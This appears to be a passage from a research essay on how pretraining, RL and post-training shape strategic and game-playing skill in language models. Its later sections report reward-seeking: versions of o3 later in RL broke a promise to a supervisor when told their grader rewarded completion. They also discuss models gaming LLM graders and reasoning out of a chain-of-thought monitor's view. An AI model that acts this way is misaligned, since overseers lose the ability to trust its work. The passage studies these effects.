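Forecasts can be accurate with enough data. Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half.

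### The ceiling also depends on the training method

The most important result for the argument about scale is that the ceiling depends on how the model is trained, not just on the base model. When Khatri and colleagues changed only the numerical precision of the model's final layer, the estimated ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer answers and using larger batches of problems both slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling. Methods that were ahead early in training sometimes fell behind later. Someone who had seen only the run with the estimated 52% ceiling might have concluded that the base model could not do better.

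A different training method might have raised the plateau in Hwang and colleagues' chess results, which is another reason to doubt that missing knowledge alone caused it. Their runs were also far shorter than Khatri and colleagues' longest run, which had 7,400 steps, although the two studies used different tasks and batch sizes.

The base model still matters. Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, reached a much higher ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model when Khatri and colleagues applied their method to it. It also surpassed the smaller model's performance using a sixth of the RL computation. This is consistent with Bansal and colleagues' finding that a larger model finished higher but did not improve more over its own starting point. Scout also differs from the smaller model in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

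The curve is harder to apply to games. In self-play, win rates against a recent copy don't show progress, so researchers would have to measure win rates against a fixed set of opponents. If those opponents were weak, the curve would level off once the model beat them all, even if it still had much to learn. The curve also allows for only one smooth rise, and nobody could have forecast the sudden jump in performance on Sun and colleagues' programming puzzles from the long plateau before it.

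### Measuring post-training in units of pretraining

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed measuring improvements from post-training by their "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which a developer would have to increase training computation to get the same improvement. This gives developers a common unit for comparing more post-training with a larger base model.

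Suppose a model scores 40%, and versions trained with 10 and 100 times as much computation score 50% and 60%. If a better prompt raises the original model's score to 55%, the prompt helps about as much as training with 32 times as much computation, because 32 is about midway between 10 and 100 on a logarithmic scale.

Davidson and colleagues estimated how much extra training computation would match the published gains from tools, prompting, scaffolds, methods of choosing among several answers, and generated training data. Matching most of these gains would take more than a fivefold increase, and matching some would take more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

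Those figures are now mainly of historical interest because they predate large-scale RL on reasoning. Khatri and colleagues put the RL for DeepSeek's R1-Zero at 3.75% of its pretraining computation, and report that OpenAI increased RL computation more than tenfold between o1 and o3. Later work examines narrower trade-offs. Scout's lead over the 8-billion-parameter model was equivalent to at least a sixfold reduction in RL computation, and the chess study estimated the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between pretraining and RL.

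The measure is awkward for strategic skill because it depends on how much scale helps. If the larger versions in the example had scored 41% and 42%, the same 15-point improvement would equal a factor of 10^15, which would mostly reflect how little pretraining helps with the task. The measure also can't separate elicitation from outside help, since a scaffold that supplies a game solver could produce a large factor too.

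### Could a base model become an expert without practice?

Whether scale alone is expected to close the gap depends on what counts as strategic training. Pretraining text includes some strategic material, so every ordinary base model has seen some. It is more useful to ask whether a model could reach expert play without SFT or RL on games.

The chess skill of GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which probably came from game records, may be the best evidence that pretraining can produce substantial strategic skill. Its estimated rating of around 1700 is respectable for an amateur but far below expert level. A larger model trained on more games would probably do better.

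However, the supply of records could run short. In the chess study, each tenfold increase in pretraining data added about 13.5 points to the 680-million-parameter model's single-attempt puzzle score, which reached 43.4% before RL. If that pace continued, reaching 95% would take several thousand times as many games as the study's full collection contained. This estimate is crude, since the pace may change and a larger model would probably need fewer games. But it gives some support to Silver and Sutton's argument, because self-play can keep generating new games as long as computation is available, while the supply of human games is limited.

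GENSTRAT is the best evidence that scale alone could close the gap, because five frontier models nearly broke even against equilibrium players in newly generated games. By that measure, models can play a new game at expert level without practicing it. But these models had extensive post-training, and their developers may have trained them on other games.

A better experiment would test base models of several sizes from one family on such games. It would then train copies of each with the same amount of RL, some on mathematics and others on unrelated games. If the largest base models played as well as the trained copies, scale would be enough. If training on mathematics closed the gap as well as training on games did, the models would have needed practice in reasoning but not in strategy.

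### What each stage adds besides game scores

Pretraining seems to improve a model's ability to reason without writing anything down, which matters a great deal in games. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining. A model that has it could work out a reply to an opponent before producing its first word.

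The models Sobotka and colleagues tested had to answer with a single letter, and they often failed to use the information they had about an opponent to choose a good move. Better pretraining might reduce that weakness without any training on games. That improvement would also make strategic reasoning harder to oversee. OpenAI's earlier study *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* notes that monitoring a model's written reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and answers.

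RL can also change whose preferences a model acts on, which is mainly a change in propensity. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in an RL run without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy was taught that its grader, the automated process that scores its work, rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other was taught the reverse.

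The models then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Later in RL | 87% | 9% |

Both versions could keep the promise or break it, so they differed mainly in what they were inclined to do. Alternatively, the later version might have been better at acting on anything it learned from the documents, which would be a capability. Results from 14 coding tests make this less likely. During RL, o3 became more responsive to the grader's preferences, but its responsiveness to differences between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little.

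The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, but did not find it.

When a language model grades a test of strategic skill, such as negotiation, a model that learns to predict and please its grader could score higher without getting better at negotiating. Results that a program can calculate, such as the final price, are less vulnerable to this problem.

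Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits become more common during RL. It predicts that more varied training, with computation held fixed, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reached a similar conclusion with a simpler model, in which enough variety let reward-seeking take over even when it was very rare at the start.

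Variety could have this effect because it reduces how often a model can be rewarded for a trick that works in only one game. Suppose a model plays 10,000 rounds in training, divided evenly among the games. A single-game trick can earn rewards in 1,000 rounds if there are 10 games, but in only 10 rounds if there are 1,000 games. A habit that helps in every game can earn rewards in all 10,000 rounds either way, so it faces much less competition from single-game tricks when there are more games.

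The prediction is about propensity, because it concerns which of a model's available strategies become common. That shift could still affect capability if the model picks up a generally useful habit, such as working out what an opponent wants before choosing a move. Researchers could test this by varying the number of distinct training games while keeping the total amount of play the same, then measuring the model's play in games of a different kind. They would also need to check whether the model had learned to predict its opponents or the process that awards points, since every training game has such a process and a habit of studying it would spread just as easily.
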